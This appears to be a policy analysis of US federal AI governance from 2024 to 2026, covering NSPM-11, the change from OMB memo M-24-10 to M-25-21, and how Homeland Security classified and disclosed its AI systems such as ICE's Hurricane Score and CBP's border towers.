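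NSM-25 stayed in force for more than sixteen months after Trump revoked the order that had called for it.

### NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026 Trump replaced NSM-25 and its associated guidance with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told national security agencies to adopt AI faster, buy from several suppliers, and make sure their systems were reliable and controllable. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance." Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance. But the memorandum has no list of high-impact uses and does not require an impact assessment or a test for discrimination before an agency uses AI.

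Its most detailed restrictions concern suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency can make exceptions, but each lasts no more than a year, and the agency head must personally report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. The Brennan Center had asked for time limits on waivers in 2023, but Trump's limit applies to exceptions to a rule that mainly protects the government from its suppliers.

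In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House argued that NSM-25 had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left them dependent on single suppliers. It did not say which mandates it meant. Rocco, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the new memorandum in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* as a way to modernise defence and intelligence institutions.

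Two former officials gave more qualified assessments in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, thinks the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as requirements that go together. In his view, the government relies on AI it cannot build itself, so it needs contracts and testing to make that AI trustworthy. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees "more continuity than change" from NSM-25, especially in the emphasis on human responsibility. He questions whether this administration will respect the limits it has written down.

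EPIC was much more critical. It argued that the memorandum "pays lip service" to rights because it gives agencies little information on how to protect them. It also objected to the references to the privacy of "American citizens," since noncitizens in the United States have constitutional and privacy rights too. The memorandum separately requires agencies to respect the Constitution, whose protections are not limited to citizens. But its privacy wording is narrower than that of ODNI's framework, which protects U.S. persons and, in some cases, anyone in the country.

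Horowitz may be right about the general principles, but EPIC has the better argument about safeguards. A commander accountable for an AI system still needs to know what to check before using it, and Trump withdrew the existing checks before their replacements were ready.

The ban on unlawful surveillance also depends on who decides what is lawful. Nguyen raises this question about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, an AI company that refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model for domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nguyen thinks Congress should set the limits. For example, agencies already maintain that they can lawfully buy location data without a warrant, so on their reading the ban would not stop them from buying such data and analysing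 it with AI.

Trump gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 90 days to issue a policy with detailed rules for governing AI in national security systems. They were to make it as consistent as appropriate with M-25-21, which had replaced M-24-10 for other government AI. A week after NSPM-11, Trump set out the committee's structure in *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, which deals with cybersecurity. According to ExecutiveGov, he also rescinded National Security Directive 42 and National Security Memorandum 8, the two documents that OMB had cited in 2024 as existing controls on these systems.

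The policy was due on 3 September 2026, but no published version was known by early December. The committee and OMB may have issued it privately, since NSPM-11 does not require them to publish it.

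## December 2024 to 2026: how agencies applied the rules and what replaced them

### Who could enforce the memo

OMB had declined to commit to particular penalties for agencies that broke the memo's rules, so enforcement depended on powers that OMB and others already had. Brennan Center staff wrote in Just Security that OMB should use its role in helping agencies draft their budget requests to press them to cut back spending on AI until they had proper safeguards. They also wanted OMB to review every agency each year, perhaps with public scorecards, and to narrow the waiver power if agencies abused it. But they recognised that OMB's effort would depend on how much a president cared about the harms of AI.

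Within agencies, the work fell mainly to the Chief AI Officers. The Center's staff doubted that these officers would have enough independence or money. Homeland Security requested $9.9 million for its officer's office, which the staff called "a rounding error" in the department's total request of $107 billion. Most of that total has nothing to do with AI, so the department's other oversight offices are a better comparison. The department requested $18 million for its privacy office, $48 million for its civil rights office and $233 million for its inspector general. Even these better-funded offices had a poor record, according to the staff. The civil rights office had not published an impact assessment of the department's operations in over a decade. This suggests that a bigger budget alone would not have made the Chief AI Officer effective.

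The staff therefore proposed that agencies investing heavily in AI make the job a separate post, as the Justice Department and the Department of Health and Human Services had done. They also proposed that Congress write the post into law, let the officers investigate harmful uses of AI, and require them to disclose documents such as impact assessments.

Inspectors general, the watchdogs Congress has placed inside agencies, could also examine how an agency used AI. The staff had little confidence in them because many were understaffed and tended to focus on internal and technical matters. Congress could also hold hearings, ask its auditors to investigate, or demand reports through its yearly spending bills.

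People harmed by an agency's AI usually could not enforce the order or the memo in court. President Trump's budget director stated the same limit explicitly in the replacement memo, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, writing that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public" (Vought, 2025). Anyone who wanted to sue needed another basis, such as the Constitution or a civil rights statute.

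### Homeland Security's inventory of December 2024

Homeland Security was a hard test for the memo because OMB's list of presumed uses covered so much of its work, including law enforcement, travel and immigration. The department published its inventory on 16 December 2024, two weeks after the deadline for the minimum practices. Eric Hysen, its Chief AI Officer, explained the decisions behind the inventory in *AI at DHS* (2024). He was also the department's Chief Information Officer, the kind of double role that had worried the Brennan Center's staff.

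| Homeland Security's AI on 16 December 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Active uses in the inventory | 158 |
| Rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses | 39 |
| Of those 39, already deployed | 29 |
| Deployed and compliant with the minimum practices | 24 |
| Deployed under an extension from OMB | 5 |
| Waivers for deployed uses | 0 |
| Listed uses that Hysen found did not meet the definitions | 27 |

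Other sources give slightly different figures. Hysen counted 40 rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses on 1 December, of which 28 were deployed. The department then retired one planned use and apparently discovered that another was already deployed. The think tank New America reported in *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* that the department first put 33 percent of its uses in these categories and ended with 20 percent. Hysen's figures put the final share at 25 percent, so New America probably used a larger total that included inactive entries.

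The inventory had listed 67 uses in 2023. For the new one, Hysen's team searched for uses missing from earlier lists, changed how it defined an entry and merged near-duplicates, so the increase does not necessarily mean that the department more than doubled its use of AI in a year.

Critics had worried a great deal about waivers, but Hysen issued none. The 27 findings mattered more because each excused a system from all of the practices, not just the single practice a waiver might have covered.

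The five extensions covered a translation app, a body scanner, a tool that extracts faces from video evidence, and two social media search products, Babel and Fivecast ONYX. Hysen said the department needed more information from vendors about training data, accuracy and monitoring. It expected to comply well before the extensions expired in December 2025.

Reviewers from the Brennan Center assessed the inventory in January 2025, in Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*. They were probably Rachel Levinson-Waldman and Spencer Reynolds, since the article's illustration appears in the article lists on their Just Security pages but not on Ayoub's.

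The reviewers called the inventory "a significant achievement" but objected that it did not explain why each system with an extension was too important to switch off. Hysen had given a general reason for the delays but had not explained this either. The reviewers were also dissatisfied with Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which had entered the same statement for each of its rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses without an extension. CBP wrote that it had identified and mitigated the risks and that the details might be sensitive. One of these uses was CBP One, an app for asylum seekers. The department had already published extensive details about the app's AI in a privacy assessment, so the claim of sensitivity was hard to believe.

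### The border towers and the Hurricane Score

CBP's surveillance towers use sensors to detect movement along the border and AI to distinguish people from animals and vehicles. Tracking people's location for law enforcement was on OMB's list, so Hysen had to presume the towers were rights-impacting. He found they were not, because agents look at every image alert before deciding whether to act. He said he would have decided differently if the AI had predicted whether someone belonged to a smuggling group, or had sent out agents without human review. He still told CBP to apply the minimum practices by 1 February 2025, because of public interest in the towers.

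The Just Security reviewers replied that the AI's whole purpose is to start a process in which agents find, stop and detain people. They also pointed to automation bias, which makes human review a weaker safeguard than it seems.

The towers are a weaker example than some other systems they mention, because an agent can usually see in the image when the AI has mistaken a cow for a person. Human review is less reliable for systems such as the tools Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to translate and extract information from phones and email. An officer who doesn't speak the language may not notice a mistranslation before it enters an investigation.

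ICE used the Hurricane Score for people it had released from detention but still monitored. The system estimated how likely someone was to stop complying, on a scale of one to five, using factors such as past violations and time in the program. According to Hysen, the score did not make or suggest decisions about detention, deportation or surveillance, and officers had to treat it as one of many inputs. He still classed it as rights-impacting because it informed their decisions.

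It is not obvious why human review took the towers out of the category but left the Hurricane Score in it. The most plausible explanation is that the score is a prediction about a particular person, while the towers only detect that a person is there. This distinction is reasonable, but OMB did not make it in the memo, and another Chief AI Officer could have made a different one.

The classification led Hysen's team to discover that ICE had not tested the algorithm enough for bias, though the agency had used it since February 2019. The team compared the scores with who had actually absconded and found that accuracy did not vary meaningfully by age, gender or nation of origin. Without the memo, ICE might have kept using the score without this test.

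The reviewers noted that the test did not address the other risks in the inventory, such as high scores for people who were unlikely to abscond. A system can also be equally accurate for every group without being very accurate for any of them, and Hysen did not publish an overall accuracy figure.

The memo did not cover a third ICE system, the Risk Classification Assessment. This system recommends whether to detain someone after an immigration arrest, so it arguably affects people more than the Hurricane Score did. Hysen decided that it was not AI because it only applies rules that people wrote, and OMB had excluded such systems from its definition of AI. He was probably right about the definition, but software that uses fixed rules can also lead ICE to detain people unfairly.

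### From M-24-10 to M-25-21

Memo M-24-10 stayed in force after Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, because OMB had also based it on statutes. Vought replaced it with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025, so its minimum practices were binding for only four months. He gave agencies a year to document their compliance with a new set of practices, so an agency that should have switched off a system in December 2024 effectively had until April 2026.

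Vought kept the basic structure but changed many of the details.

| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Rights-impacting AI and safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI |
| Test | Output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights; for safety, the potential for harm is enough | Output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety |
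| Presumed uses | 28 categories | 15 categories, some of them broader |
| Before use | Impact assessment, testing and independent evaluation | Much the same, plus a signature from the person accepting the risk |
| Discrimination | Separate duties to look for disparities and reduce them | Part of the impact assessment and monitoring |
| Duties to affected people | Notice, human review and, in many cases, a human alternative | Human review and appeal "when appropriate" |
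| Findings on listed uses | Chief AI Officer decides and informs OMB within 30 days | An "appropriate agency official" decides and informs the Chief AI Officer, who gives OMB the finding on request |
| Waivers | Chief AI Officer decides on either of two grounds and informs OMB within 30 days | The same |
| Public disclosure | AI inventory and summaries of findings and waivers | The same |
| Pilot programs | No exemption | Exempt if limited in scale and duration and certified by the Chief AI Officer |

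The Brookings Institution and Sorelle Friedler have emphasised the continuity between the two memos, and the table partly supports this view. The new administration had promised to remove barriers to AI, but it still required impact assessments and testing, and told agencies to stop using systems that did not comply. It also left the waiver rules that the Brennan Center had criticised almost unchanged.

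Under M-25-21, agencies manage AI internally much as before, but people affected by AI lost important protections. An agency no longer has to tell people that AI contributed to a decision against them, which makes the right to appeal less useful. It also no longer has to offer a human alternative or test separately for disparities between demographic groups.

Vought also changed how an agency decides whether a use is high-impact. He wrote that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight," which makes it harder to exempt a system merely because someone reviews its output. But he weakened the presumption for listed uses. M-24-10 presumed that a listed use counted if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, while M-25-21 applies the presumption only to AI that already "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. Read literally, M-25-21 lets an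 agency conclude that a system isn't a principal basis and skip the written finding, though Homeland Security has continued to label some uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be.

The Brennan Center had objected that Chief AI Officers had conflicting jobs. Vought encouraged agencies to let the officials accountable for a program's results decide whether to accept risk, though those officials may want to use the AI even more than the Chief AI Officer does. The Chief AI Officer can overrule them on whether a use is high-impact, but only after reviewing their decision.

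### Homeland Security's inventories in 2026

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) kept publishing its AI inventories under Trump. It reissued the 2024 version on 30 April 2025, when the American Immigration Council, an advocacy group, counted 105 active uses at the major immigration agencies. It published another version in January 2026, and in February the Government Accountability Office found that this version contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). But an agency could fill in the required fields without having finished the safeguards. The January inventory described every safeguard for a licence-plate tool used by ICE as "in-progress."

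Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. Homeland Security, which had more than 50 high-impact uses, did not publish its updated information until July. As FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) described, the department had filled in most of the missing sections on risk management, but had also changed how it classified several systems:

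- CBP downgraded an identity tool for travellers to "presumed high-impact but determined not." It gave no reason and deleted the risk information it had published earlier.
- The department also downgraded a visa database with facial recognition, explaining that its officers use the system as an advanced search tool and that its output is not a principal basis for any decision.
- The Transportation Security Administration upgraded a screening tool to high-impact. It described the safeguards but said that an appeal process was not applicable.
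- ICE moved its licence-plate tool back to a pilot, though the tool had been operational since September 2025. It gave no reason and removed the safeguard information.
- ICE retired the Hurricane Score.

Staff may have completed the work on time and published it late, so the delay does not prove that the department was using unsafe systems between April and July. But outsiders could not check, and FedScoop reported no response from OMB.

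The licence-plate tool is the most worrying case. Vought had exempted pilots so that agencies could try AI on a small scale, and a tool that has been running for months does not fit that purpose well. ICE may have cut back its use of the tool, but it didn't say so. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that a decision to lower a system's risk "requires the most explanation" but comes with the least.

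FedScoop did not mention any waivers in the July update, and no published waiver by Homeland Security under M-25-21 is known. As in 2024, the department relied more on classification than on waivers, and it could now also call a system a pilot.

Inventories have also been out of date or incomplete. In July, ICE revealed that it had been using a real-time translation service in immigration interviews since June 2025, although the previous inventory listed it as not yet deployed. ICE now classed the service as high-impact. This seems to be the same tool that the Brennan Center's reviewers discussed in January 2025, when the department had decided that it did not affect rights. If so, the department later came to agree with the reviewers.

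Much of what the public knows about ICE's and CBP's AI comes from journalists. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) cites reports on an ICE app that maps possible deportation targets and on agents photographing protesters with an identification app. Emily Froude, a research analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward who wrote in a personal capacity, argues that Homeland Security still avoids the high-impact category by pointing to human review, reasoning she calls a fallacy. Under M-25-21 she has a stronger case than the 2025 reviewers had, because Vought had said that human oversight does not settle whether a use is high-impact. But an agency can still argue that the AI's output is not a principal basis for a decision, and nobody outside the executive branch can overrule it.

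Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (October 2026) concluded in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's "minimal transparency standards." Their conclusion is compatible with the auditors' February finding, which concerned whether the required information was present.

The same month, Homeland Security gave its Chief AI Officer a much broader power to waive the department's own AI policy. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the officer can waive any requirement in it, including the bans on certain uses. A department's policy cannot override OMB's, so OMB's minimum practices and the two grounds for waiving them still apply. In 2024 Hysen had said that the department met the higher standard where its rules differed from OMB's, but the officer can now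 waive the department's rules where they are stricter.

### Ayoub's work since 2025

Ayoub has no known published comment on M-25-21 or these inventories. His latest known article, *No Warrant, No Problem*, written with Hannah James, appeared in Just Security on 17 August 2026. It is about administrative subpoenas, which let an agency demand records relevant to an investigation without a judge's advance approval or probable cause.

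Ayoub and James write that Homeland Security has issued scores of these subpoenas to identify online critics of its immigration enforcement. When people challenged the subpoenas in court, the department withdrew them, so judges could not rule on the practice. Ayoub and James want Congress to require a warrant for several kinds of sensitive data, including location records and private messages. They say this is especially urgent because AI can help agencies combine seemingly harmless information to expose a person's beliefs, associations or health. They do not discuss either OMB memo.

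They rely partly on *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), in which the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to compel a company to hand over cell phone location records, even for a short period. The ruling strengthens the privacy argument Ayoub made in 2024 about purchased data. But like *Carpenter*, it concerns records the government compels companies to hand over, so agencies can still argue that it doesn't cover data they buy.
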